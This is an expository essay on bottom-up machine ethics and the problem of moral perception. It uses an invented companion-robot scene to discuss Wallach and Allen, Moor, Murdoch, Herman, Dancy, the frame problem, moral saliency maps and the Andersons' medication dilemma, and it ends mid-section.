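# Bottom-up machine ethics: how an artificial agent could recognise that a situation matters morally

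## The question and a robot at home

Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable computers and robots to make moral decisions. It studies the conduct of the machines themselves, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers. Researchers also call it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. Since 2000 they have used the term artificial moral agent for the machine they hope to build, one that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. In top-down machine ethics, designers write a moral theory or a set of rules into the machine. In bottom-up machine ethics, the machine acquires its moral responses from cases, examples, rewards or human text. With either method, the machine has to recognise that a situation matters morally before it can decide well what to do.

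In this invented scene, an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a companion robot that cleans, fetches things and talks with her. One morning she tells it to vacuum the living room. Its camera picks up two of her evening pills on the carpet, a fresh bruise on her arm, an empty wine bottle beside the chair and a pair of green curtains. A radio is playing. As the robot rolls towards the pills, she says, "Don't tell my daughter." Nobody has told the robot that this is a moral problem.

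A human visitor would probably stop at this point. The pills suggest a missed dose, and the bottle suggests a reason for it. The bruise could come from a fall, or from another person. Her request counts against telling anyone, since a grown woman has a say in who hears about her health. Facts like these, which count for or against doing something, are morally relevant features. The curtains are not one, and the radio probably isn't either, but nothing in the camera image marks the difference. The instruction to vacuum makes the pills' relevance even harder to recognise, because for that task they are debris.

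*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) points out that a good chess computer wins games and a good robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. People judge both against a known purpose. Engineers are very good at building for such purposes, but there is "no clear task specification for moral behavior". A robot that sucks up the pills has done well if it is judged only on cleaning the floor. The same article describes the driverless trains of its day as "ethically oblivious". Nobody blames an oblivious machine for the harm it does, but this does little for the people who get hurt. The article concludes that a system meant to minimise harm "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences".

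### Functional morality and its two axes

Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen developed these ideas in the book *Moral Machines* (2009). They aimed for what they called functional morality, a more modest goal than moral agency in the full human sense, and set aside the question of whether a machine could have the latter. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their starting point, that moral agents "monitor and regulate their behavior" in light of the harms they may cause and the duties they may neglect. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) had already described functional morality as a machine's capacity to "assess and respond to moral challenges". Neither description mentions feeling or consciousness, though philosophers dispute how far a machine can get without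 them.

Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) come closer to a test in *Consciousness and Ethics*. They call a system functionally moral if it can evaluate whether the courses of action open to it are safe, appropriate and morally or socially acceptable. This is useful, but much depends on which courses of action the system considers. If the robot compares only two routes across the carpet, it can evaluate both correctly and pick the safer one without ever considering whether to stop and ask her about the pills.

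The same article defines a moral choice very broadly, as any choice influenced by consideration for its effects on others. Runaway trolleys and other famous dilemmas are only a small part of the subject under this definition. Putting off the vacuuming until her radio play ends would also count, so the radio can matter after all. Particularists, who doubt that morality rests on general principles, often cite cases of this sort. Oddly, though, the definition implies that a robot that vacuums up the pills with no consideration for anybody has made no moral choice, even though this is exactly the failure a designer should worry about.

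Wallach and Allen place machines along two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article written with Wallach's help, explains that autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and sensitivity concerns the inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. A machine can rank high on one axis and low on the other. An aircraft autopilot does a great deal by itself but has almost no ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on medical ethics may take in many morally relevant facts but only display its advice.

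The thermostat is a slightly misleading illustration because it suggests that sensitivity only requires the right sensor. The robot in the living room has sensors that capture the woman's bruise and her words. But it may lack any process that connects discoloured skin with the possibility that she fell, and so with what it ought to do next, and better cameras would not make it more ethically sensitive.

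Machines low on both axes have what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, meaning that the moral significance of what they do lies entirely with the people who design and use them. This can work well when designers can anticipate a situation and write the response in advance, as in Yale Scientific's example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. In a later talk at the Carnegie Council, Wallach sounded less sure about the refused medicine, calling it simple on one level but "not necessarily a simple problem to fully solve". He also said that operational morality depends on a closed context, in which designers know more or less what the machine will encounter.

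A home is not a closed context. Designers can write one routine for refused pills and another for a resident who falls, but they are unlikely to have one for the combination of pills on the carpet, a bruise, a bottle and a request for silence during a cleaning job. If they added one, the next household would produce another situation they had not listed, and functional morality is meant for such situations.

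The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that Wallach and Allen emphasised autonomy too much and so neglected more mundane solutions. Factories and mines keep their robots away from most people. Lifts are a kind of robot train, but they raise no trolley problems because the shaft prevents collisions. Where separation fails, a responsible human can stay in control. These are good points about factories and lifts, but they help less here because nobody can separate a companion robot from the person it keeps company. Handing the hard cases to a human is more promising, but the robot then has to recognise which cases are hard. Otherwise a human would have to watch the living room all day, and the woman might reasonably object to that more than to anything the robot does.

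### Moor's four kinds of agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines differently, by how ethics enters into what they do. The table below lists the kinds he distinguishes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, and the right-hand column applies them to the household robot.

| Kind | Moor's account and example | The household robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. | Any vacuum cleaner that might swallow a pill. |
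| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in, usually about safety. A cockpit device that warns of nearby ground. | A vacuum cleaner that halts when it touches a foot. |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can "identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations" and make sensitive decisions. Asimov's fictional robots. | A robot that connects the pills, the bruise and the request, and changes its plan. |
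| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human. | No household robot needs to be one for the purposes of the scene. |

Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target, because full agents are too ambitious, at least for now, and stopping at implicit agents is "to be content with too little". An explicit agent acts from ethics, whereas an implicit one merely acts in accordance with it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner stops short of the pills because they trip an obstacle sensor. The outcome is fine, but the woman's health played no part in why the machine stopped, and it would have sucked up the pills if they had been a little smaller.

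In his summary, Moor describes explicit agents as having "general principles or rules of ethical conduct" that they adjust to fit the situation. But he also allows in the same article that a machine might get its ethical insight through training a neural network, or through a genetic algorithm, which breeds better programs by variation and selection. A trained network may contain no identifiable principle, so the table's wording is better for bottom-up designs. It requires only that the machine identify ethical information and process it, and it puts identifying first.

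In 2009, before language models, Moor thought the most serious objection to the whole enterprise was that computers lacked common sense, since they did well in defined domains and badly in open ones. The objection applies mostly to identifying situations that matter morally, because a robot needs ordinary knowledge about pills, wine and daughters to see that anything in the living room needs attention.

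### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The usual classification of designs comes from *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Wallach and the consultant Iva Smit. Its goal is artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents, with sensitivity to values, ethics and legality as an intermediate goal. Wallach and colleagues trace the older distinction between top-down and bottom-up designs to James Gips in 1991 and to a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, and credit the later work with proposing to combine the two.

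A top-down approach starts with an ethical theory, works out what a computer would need in order to follow it, and designs the algorithms to match. Under utilitarianism, the standard example, the robot would list its options, estimate how each would affect the welfare of everyone concerned, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Wallach notes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that this calculation needs extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. In the living room, the robot would need to know the odds that the woman missed a dose, the harm if she did, and what her daughter would do if she heard about it. The robot would also face the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling what is relevant to a decision without checking everything it knows.

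In a bottom-up approach, as Wallach describes it, the machine learns without explicit rules, by trying different actions and receiving a reward when its behaviour is morally praiseworthy. One could train the household robot in thousands of simulated living rooms and reward it whenever it stops for medicine on the floor.

A hybrid approach combines learned responses with stated principles. Wallach's example is virtue ethics, a tradition found in Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism, in which people acquire good character through practice but have named virtues to aim at. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, expect that hybrids will eventually be necessary and that their designers must specify how the learned and principled parts interact. This matters because the two parts can conflict. If the robot has learned to keep confidences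 but also has a fixed rule to report injuries, they conflict over whether it should report the woman's bruise.

According to Wallach and colleagues, a bottom-up design may use a prior theory, but "only as a way of specifying the task for the system". The theory cannot dictate the implementation method or the control structure, which is the part of a program that determines how it compares options and chooses one. A utilitarian can therefore build a bottom-up robot by scoring each practice run on how much better off the residents are at the end, then using those scores to train the robot. The trained robot might contain no calculation of welfare. If the robot instead ran the same theory as a procedure before each action, the design would be top-down.

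This doesn't settle whether there is a theory behind the training, which theory it is, what the machine looks like inside once it has learned, or who chose the examples and rewards. Wallach writes that in bottom-up approaches the goal, if there is one, is more like "an ideal to be discovered", and admits that nobody knows quite what goal to set for a machine that evolves its morality. In practice somebody sets one anyway, and somebody chooses the examples, so a robot trained with simulated residents who never have bruises has no chance to learn that bruises matter.

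Some systems are also hard to categorize. Allen and colleagues described a program for questions of informed consent as a learning model based on prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Four years later, Wallach and colleagues listed work on the same duties by the program's research group under top-down theories. Both descriptions are defensible, because a philosopher supplied the idea of such duties and the program learned from examples how to apply them. It is more informative to ask what a system's designers fixed in advance and what they left to learning.

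The approach has also acquired newer names. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell began to speak of "value alignment", the first version of the idea was that machines would learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach recalls telling Russell that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality, and that Russell did not know what that meant.

### Noticing, judging, acting

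Suppose the robot vacuums up the pills and carries on to the hallway. Someone who sees only this can't tell what went wrong. Perhaps the robot didn't distinguish the pills from crumbs. Perhaps it picked out the pills, the bruise and the request, but concluded that a clean carpet mattered more. Or it may have concluded that it should stop and ask her about last night's dose, but the software that drives the wheels kept following the old plan. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

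We can ask separately whether an artificial moral agent notices a moral problem, whether it judges rightly, and whether it acts on its judgement. Yale Scientific asks the first question this way: "How does a system even know it is in a morally significant situation?" Here, a machine "notices" a morally relevant feature if that feature changes what it goes on to consider, which doesn't imply that the machine is aware.

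A robot can also notice some of what matters morally and miss the rest. It might respond to the pills and the bruise by telephoning the daughter at once, having treated the woman's last remark as chatter. It would have overlooked privacy altogether, though its mistake would look like bad judgement about privacy. Noticing too much is a problem too, because people will soon switch off a robot that raises the alarm at every empty bottle.

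The distinction between noticing and judging affects how test results should be read. Whoever wrote the question "Should a care robot tell a daughter that her mother missed her medication?" has already noticed the moral issue, left out irrelevant details such as the curtains, and stated the conflict. A machine that answers well has therefore shown some ability to judge, but not to notice. To test noticing, one has to give the machine all the details of the room along with the instruction to vacuum. If the machine replies only in text, even this test provides little evidence of what a physical robot would do.

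Moor suggests testing robots either by comparing their decisions with human ones or by asking them to justify their decisions, and prefers justifications because humans disagree so much about ethics. Justifications would also help to tell the failures apart, since a robot explaining why it kept vacuuming will either mention the pills or not. They are weaker evidence if the robot composes its explanation afterwards, with no connection to what caused its behaviour. Moor also distinguishes between whether a robot can decide well and whether it should decide at all. A robot may be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, and that person may still prefer to choose it, so the second question remains open even when the robot notices, judges and acts well.

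How much a machine needs to notice depends on where it works. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that artificial agents will ever have full moral competence, but thinks they may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality. Moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, plays a smaller role in those domains but a very large one in the woman's living room.

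## Why noticing a moral problem is a task of its own

Most moral theories explain how to choose between actions, for example by which outcomes to prefer or which duties to obey. They assume that the person choosing already knows there is a moral choice to make. From the 1960s onwards, a few philosophers objected that this leaves out the first step, noticing that choice. Someone can reason flawlessly about the moral problems she notices and still behave badly because she notices so few of them, and the same could be true of a companion robot.

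### Seeing comes before choosing

Iris Murdoch, the Oxford philosopher and novelist, argued that noticing a moral problem is a task of its own in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review. She wrote that the moral philosophy of her day treated a person like a customer in a shop, who inspects the goods objectively and then chooses, and that it found moral interest only in the choice. Murdoch answered, "I can only choose within the world I can see." She held that seeing clearly takes effort, and that most of the business of choosing is over before the moment of choice.

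Murdoch's main example is a mother, M, who thinks that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves beautifully towards her throughout. Then M suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died in the meantime, so only M can have changed. She calls M's effort attention, a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

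Little of this applies to a robot. Functional morality has no place for a moral improvement that never affects behaviour, and nobody expects a robot to love anyone. The claim about order still applies, because a planning program draws up its options from a description of the room. If that description leaves out the pills, asking about them will not be among the options.

Lawrence Blum took up Murdoch's idea with more everyday cases in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994). In one, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train with no free seats. A woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but isn't paying her much attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. If someone asked John whether people should give up their seats to passengers in discomfort, he would probably agree, so his principles are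 not at fault. Blum concludes that principles and skill at deliberation may achieve nothing unless a person perceives moral situations as moral.

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, compare two accounts of what perception like Joan's consists of. One is that she perceives moral properties themselves, much as she perceives colours and shapes. This is controversial, partly because moral properties don't seem to have a distinctive look. Vance and Werner prefer a more modest account, in which attention tends to go to the features that make a moral difference, such as a person wincing, and a change in where attention goes can change the decision. On this account, it is enough for Joan to see the strain in the woman's arms, without also seeing an obligation to help.

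The modest answer suits machines better because engineers can check whether a program gives the bruise priority over the curtains, and whether changing that priority changes what the robot does. Vance and Werner also distinguish functional salience, which is what a system prioritises for processing and action, from phenomenal salience, which is how a thing figures in conscious experience. Functional morality needs only functional salience. Philosophers still dispute whether Joan's advantage lies in perception itself or in quick thinking just after it, but this hardly matters for a robot as long as the robot considers the bruise.

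In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Blum identifies three points at which attention can fail. A person may not notice that a situation calls for attention. She may notice but be too resentful or self-absorbed to concentrate on anyone else. Or she may concentrate and still see the other person falsely. Blum also criticises Murdoch for blaming private fantasy for nearly all these failures and saying little about stereotypes, which people absorb from their society without choosing to. A robot has no ego to overcome, but it can absorb stereotypes if it learns from human text. People who assume that old people bruise easily may never wonder whether yesterday's visitor caused a bruise, and a machine trained on what they write may not either.

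Someone can be perceptive without being good. Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, reads other people's vanity accurately and uses what he learns to harm them. A fraudster telephoning the 82-year-old could exploit the information about the bottle and the missed pills. Perception alone also cannot settle some moral questions, such as whether society should enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*.

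### When to test a maxim

Followers of Kant also need to notice moral problems, even though they have a procedure for judging actions. They take the maxim of an action, which is roughly the principle "I will do this, in these circumstances, for this purpose", and ask whether they could will that everyone act on it. But they have to decide when to use the procedure, since nobody tests the maxim of tying a shoelace. They also have to decide what to put into the maxim. The same movement of the machine in the living room fits both "I will clean the carpet when its owner asks me to", which passes easily, and "I will destroy someone's medicine in order to clean her carpet", which presumably fails.

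The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman argued in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people learn "rules of moral salience" as part of their upbringing. These rules help them pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, such as an injury, a deception or somebody's need for help, but don't settle whether an act is wrong. Someone who has learned the rule about deception, for example, knows that deceiving people needs a justification. She therefore knows that she should stop and test her maxim (the principle she would be acting on), and that the maxim has to mention the deception.

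In one of Herman's best-known examples, a passer-by sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, feels sympathy, and goes over to help. He sees that the person needs help but misses that they are probably stealing, and more sympathy would only make him more willing to help them do it.

People learn Herman's rules from their community, and communities can teach bad ones. Slaveholding societies, for example, trained children not to see certain injuries as injuries. Herman thinks that although people don't first acquire such rules by reasoning, they can correct them by asking whether they express respect for persons. In her 1997 Tanner Lectures, *Moral Literacy*, she compared the wider competence to the ability to read.

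Other Kantians accept the need for something like this but disagree about what follows from it. Brewer, in *Rethinking our Maxims* (2001), agrees that virtue requires ingrained patterns of awareness, and argues that Kantians must then change their idea of a maxim. If a person's emotions and desires affect what she notices, they also affect which maxim she tests. This makes it harder to say how far she is responsible for considerations that never occurred to her. Sabina Vaccarino Bremner turns to Kant's own theory of reflective judgement, in which a person starts from a particular case and looks for a concept to fit it. On this reading, an awkward case can lead someone to revise a principle as well as apply it.

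A designer could use Herman's list of features as a specification. The robot would check each scene for injury, need, deception and so on, and start moral deliberation only when it found one. This top-down design for noticing could be followed by a learned system for judging, but checking a scene for these features is difficult.

Psychologists reached a similar division of labour by another route. In the 1980s James Rest, at the University of Minnesota, asked what has to happen in a person for moral behaviour to occur, and arrived at four components:

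- Moral sensitivity: interpreting the situation, including who is involved, what one could do and how each action would affect them.
- Moral judgement: working out which of those actions is right.
- Moral motivation: giving the right action priority over other aims.
- Moral character: having the persistence and skill to carry it out.

Sensitivity comes first in Rest's list, but he did not think people go through the components in strict order. Someone who sees that the right action would require a large sacrifice may reinterpret the situation so that it no longer seems to require anything of her. Rest developed the model partly in response to Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development by giving people dilemmas, most famously one about a man who could save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The moral problem in such dilemmas is already identified, so they test judgement rather than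 sensitivity. Psychologists have since devised separate measures of moral sensitivity, and researchers now apply the idea to language models.

Rest's last two components distinguish two reasons why a robot that judges correctly might still not act. It may put its cleaning schedule first, or its control software may be unable to carry out the action.

### Why more rules don't solve it

Suppose the designers do write rules for noticing. An old argument suggests that they can't finish the job that way. Blum relies on a version of it when he describes moral judgement as the process that bridges the gap between rules and particular situations. In the living room it goes like this:

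1. The robot has a rule that if the resident has missed her medicine, it should ask her about it.
2. The camera does not supply "missed medicine". It supplies two pale discs on a dark carpet, and the rule has no application until something turns the discs into a missed dose.
3. The designers therefore add a second rule, that small pale discs on the floor of someone who takes tablets count as a missed dose.
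4. This rule has conditions too. The discs could be mints or buttons, or tablets that she dropped last night and replaced, and the robot has to tell which.
5. A third rule, for telling tablets from mints, applies only once something has described the discs in its terms, for example as having a line scored across the middle.
6. Either the rules go on forever, or at some point the robot describes what is in front of it without consulting another rule.

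Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that applying a rule takes judgement, and that any rules for judgement would also take judgement to apply. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught as doctrine, which comes close to recommending a bottom-up approach.

The regress argument is consistent with the fact that computers, which only follow rules, can recognise a tablet. The argument concerns rules whose conditions are about tablets, harm or neglect, and it shows that a chain of such rules has to end in something other than another rule of that kind. A trained neural network is one candidate. The rules it follows are for multiplying and adding numbers. They don't mention tablets, and the machine needs no judgement to apply them. A fixed sensor is another candidate. A smoke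 alarm ends the regress by going off when the particles in its chamber reach a certain level, and it needs no concept of fire to do so.

Recognising a chair raises the same difficulty, so the regress does not show that moral perception is beyond machines, or even that it is special. The moral case is harder because its instances have so little in common. While tablets look more or less alike, neglect can look like an empty fridge, a fridge full of spoiled food, or a telephone that never rings.

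### The frame problem

Even with a perfect description of the room, the robot would have to search through far too many facts to find the ones that bear on what it is about to do. The artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a technical version of this problem in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in formal logic. A statement that vacuuming makes the carpet clean does not imply that the curtains are still green afterwards. The programmer has to say so separately, and 100 actions and 1,000 facts may require up to 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians later found compact ways to write these statements. By then, philosophers were also using the problem's name, "the frame problem", for the wider difficulty of telling what is relevant to a decision.

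In 1984 Daniel Dennett used a story about three robots to show how hard it is to work out what is relevant. Each robot needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this information but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. The second robot is designed to deduce the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can distinguish relevant from irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

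The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons drew a moral conclusion from this in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind manipulates representations by rules like those in a computer program. But almost any piece of knowledge can turn out to bear on almost any question. Whether the wine matters depends on which pills the woman takes, and whether the radio matters might depend on whether she always switches it off before bed. A system that followed explicit rules would have to search everything it knew or use a rule about what to skip, and that rule would sooner or later exclude something relevant. People still judge relevance quickly and fairly well, so they probably don't do it by following such rules.

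Moral questions are open-ended in the same way. Horgan and Timmons therefore think the frame problem supports the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot capture all of morality and that people can master it anyway.

Horgan and Timmons's second claim seems better supported than their first. People learn to speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, but this doesn't show that the grammar has no rules. Likewise, some exceptionless moral principle could be true even if no human or machine ever judged a case by applying it. A utilitarian could accept everything Horgan and Timmons say about psychology and still keep the principle as a standard for what is right. But the second claim is the useful one for designing machines, because it means that a system could acquire moral competence without anyone first writing down the principles.

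Trained networks have changed the practical side of the problem. Training shapes how a language model responds when wine and sleeping tablets occur together, so the model does not go through a list of facts to decide that one matters to the other. It therefore avoids the failure of Dennett's third robot, but it can still get relevance wrong, and it will give no sign when it has left something out.

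### Features that change direction

Herman's rules suggest that injury or deception always deserves attention. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that features matter so consistently. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from a friend and then learning that the friend had stolen it from the library. Normally, borrowing a book from someone is a reason to return it to them. Dancy says that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to take the book to the library.

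Dancy's particularism goes further than the idea of a prima facie duty, which still counts for something when another duty overrides it. On his view, the same feature can count in favour of an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. He thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is ordinarily a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

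The woman's "Don't tell my daughter" can also favour different actions in different situations. Usually it is a reason for the robot to keep quiet. But if the bruise came from a visitor who is still in the kitchen, and she says it loudly enough for him to hear, the same words are a reason to get help. A robot with the rule that requests for privacy always count against telling anyone would notice the right feature but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

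Generalists, who think that morality does rest on principles, have several answers. One is that Dancy has described his features too coarsely. Having borrowed the book from its rightful owner, they say, counts the same way every time, and so does having received a request that the woman made freely. Another is that a finite list of features may suffice even if they interact. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts, so there can be principles even if what counts varies from case to case. If all that ever matters is harm, consent, ownership, promises and a few dozen other features, together with the ways they modify one another, the list may be long and the principles complicated, but both will be finite.

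Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection to particularism in 2000. They argued that people learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they could not do if right actions had no pattern in common. A particularist can reply that the pattern may be too intricate for anyone to state as a principle. This reply has some plausibility because a trained network can sort new cases successfully even when nobody can say what rule it uses. *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018) discusses how to implement Dancy's particularism as a bottom-up approach, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea on small neural networks. The dispute extends to moral perception. Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu explains that both sides agree that people can perceive moral properties, but generalists hold that rules play an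 essential part in perceiving them.

Even if the generalists are right about the list, it would not help the robot much. Harm and consent might be on a finite list of things that matter morally, but the camera can detect only signs of them, and there is no obvious end to those signs. Vance and Werner note that any perceptible feature could make a moral difference in the right context. Their example is the colour red, which is irrelevant nearly everywhere but matters when a driver has just gone through a red light and hit someone. Even the green curtains could matter. If they were still closed at three in the afternoon, a neighbour might reasonably ring the bell. The robot has only evidence of this kind to work from, even though a generalist would be right to say that what matters is the woman's safety and not the curtains themselves.

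### Four ways to get it wrong

"The robot failed to notice" can describe at least four quite different faults, and a test that reveals one may not reveal the others.

The robot may fail to detect the feature. It may mistake the pills for crumbs and vacuum them up, or leave the bruise out of its description of the scene because the bruise is in shadow. This is the only one of the four faults for which better cameras and object recognition are the main remedy.

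The robot may also detect the feature without treating it as moral. Suppose it correctly labels the objects as two prescription tablets, picks them up so that they won't clog the brush, and drops them in the bin. It has connected the tablets with tidiness and not with her health. People do this as well. In another of Blum's examples, a white man called Tim is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi passes them and stops for him, and he gets in, relieved. He may well have seen it go past them, but it doesn't strike him as an injustice. Asking Tim or the robot to list everything in the scene would not reveal the fault.

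The opposite error is a false alarm, as when the robot sees an empty wine bottle left over from a birthday dinner and asks the woman whether she has a drinking problem. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms, because most of what happens in a home needs no moral attention. If the robot assesses 200 scenes a day, one in a thousand calls for a response, and it wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the rest, it will produce about ten false alarms a day. Even if it never misses a real problem, it will raise only one justified alarm every five days. With fifty false alarms for each justified one, the woman would be sensible to ignore it. Designers can make the robot less sensitive, but then it will miss more real problems. Testers can't measure this fault with a set of stories that all contain a moral problem, since a machine that raised the alarm every time would get full marks.

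The last fault is failing to see that information is missing. Here the robot notices the pills, the bruise, the bottle and the request, and treats all of them as morally relevant. It concludes that she got drunk, forgot her tablets and fell over, and it calls the doctor. But it does not know whether she took replacement tablets, whether the bottle is from last night, or how she got the bruise, and it went ahead as if it did. It should have asked her. This fault is easy to overlook because the robot will mention all the right things when it explains its decision. Vance and Werner want an account of moral perception to explain three abilities: finding the relevant features salient, framing the situation as a moral one, and identifying its features accurately. An agent could have all three and still fail to notice that it lacks information.

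### A moral saliency map

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) suggest how a machine might notice moral problems. They argue that machine ethics should learn from Aristotle, for whom practical wisdom depends on experience of particular situations. They object that the trolley problem presents a moral situation that has already been identified, whereas a machine in the world has to detect it. Their example is a bus ride, which is not usually a moral matter. But when an elderly lady gets on and all the seats are taken, someone should stand up. Deciding this is easy, and the challenge is to be attentive enough to notice her.

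They also give an engineering reason for attention. If a ball rolls into the road, a self-driving car doesn't have time to work out every consequence of every possible action. It has to select a small part of the incoming information and ignore the rest, which is what visual attention does for animals and some robots.

Their model comes from research on vision. A saliency map assigns every point in an image a number for how strongly it attracts attention. In the classic design the program computes separate maps for simple features, such as colour and orientation, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

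S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

Here S is the saliency of a point, each F is the strength of one feature there, and each w is that feature's weight. A red coat in a grey crowd gets a high total, so the system looks there first. Berberich and Diepold propose adding moral saliency to the sum. The elderly lady would then raise the total at her location, and the resulting moral saliency map would guide the machine's attention towards her.

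They describe two ways to build it. The first, which they call bottom-up attention, following vision science, uses features and weights like those in the formula. They suggest that emotions could do part of this work, since it is faster to notice the lady through a feeling of care than by reasoning about who most needs a seat. The second, which they call top-down attention but which machine ethics would call bottom-up, learns from data. Vision researchers record where people look in many images and train a network to predict it. A machine could learn moral attention similarly, from the thanks it gets for standing up or from watching people of good character. The main drawback, in their view, is that a machine trained this way can hardly give reasons for its results.

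The proposal identifies the right problem, but it is a sketch. It doesn't list the moral features, assign them weights, or set the level of saliency at which the machine should stop what it is doing. One suggestion is to use unsupervised learning, in which a program groups data without labels, to separate the situations that require moral action from the rest. But such a program groups things by the strongest similarities in the data, so it might well sort bus rides by crowding or weather instead.

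The formula also can't fully handle the bus example. Berberich and Diepold observe that the lady's saliency increases if there are no free seats, and that the machine would have to know about such relations. In a plain weighted sum, a full bus adds the same amount whether or not she is on it. Getting their result requires another term that multiplies the two features, so that it contributes only when both are present. Dancy's cases would need such terms with negative weights, to reverse the direction of a feature. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and 100 features already give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A network can learn some of these from examples, but then the choice of examples matters a great deal. Eye-tracking data show where people look, which is not always where they ought to look. Berberich and Diepold remark that many people on a real bus would be looking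 at their phones.

Finally, a map of an image can only highlight what is in the image. An added channel for speech could perhaps capture the woman's request to keep quiet, which came through the microphone. It is less clear how the map could show information the robot does not yet have, such as her answer to a question it has not asked.

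## The medication-reminding robot: a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts

Berberich and Diepold did not specify the weights in their formula. By then, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, had spent more than a decade quantifying a much narrower problem. A robot reminds a competent adult patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot can either accept the refusal or notify an overseer, typically a physician. Machine ethicists call this the medication dilemma, and several groups have since tried their own designs on it.

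To work out what the robot should do, the Andersons ask ethicists which action is better in particular situations, and a program then looks for a principle that agrees with every verdict. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, start from prima facie duties because they think theories with a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, have exceptions. Defenders of prima facie duties have given no rule for settling conflicts between them, and hold that the right answer is intuitively obvious in each case. The Andersons treat those intuitions as data and try to infer the missing rule.

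### Turning a refusal into numbers

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, begin with ethically relevant features, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. They use a whole number to represent how far an action involves each feature, and pair each feature with a duty to minimise or maximise it. An action that involves one degree of harm scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm, and one that respects the patient's autonomy to one degree scores 1 on the duty to maximise that respect. The program represents an action only as a list, or tuple, of these scores.

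A case compares two actions by subtracting one action's tuple of scores from the other's. If only harm and autonomy are at stake, keeping quiet about a harmful refusal scores (−1, 1) and notifying the overseer scores (1, −1). The difference in favour of notifying is (2, −2), or two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. The full medication version adds benefit, which is scored from −2 to 2 so that an ethicist can distinguish a small benefit from a large one. Harm and autonomy are scored from −1 to 1.

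The table works through three refusals, with illustrative values in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| What the refusal means | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Ethicist's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient will come to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
| The patient will be a little less comfortable | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Do not notify |
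| The patient will lose a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

### From three verdicts to a principle

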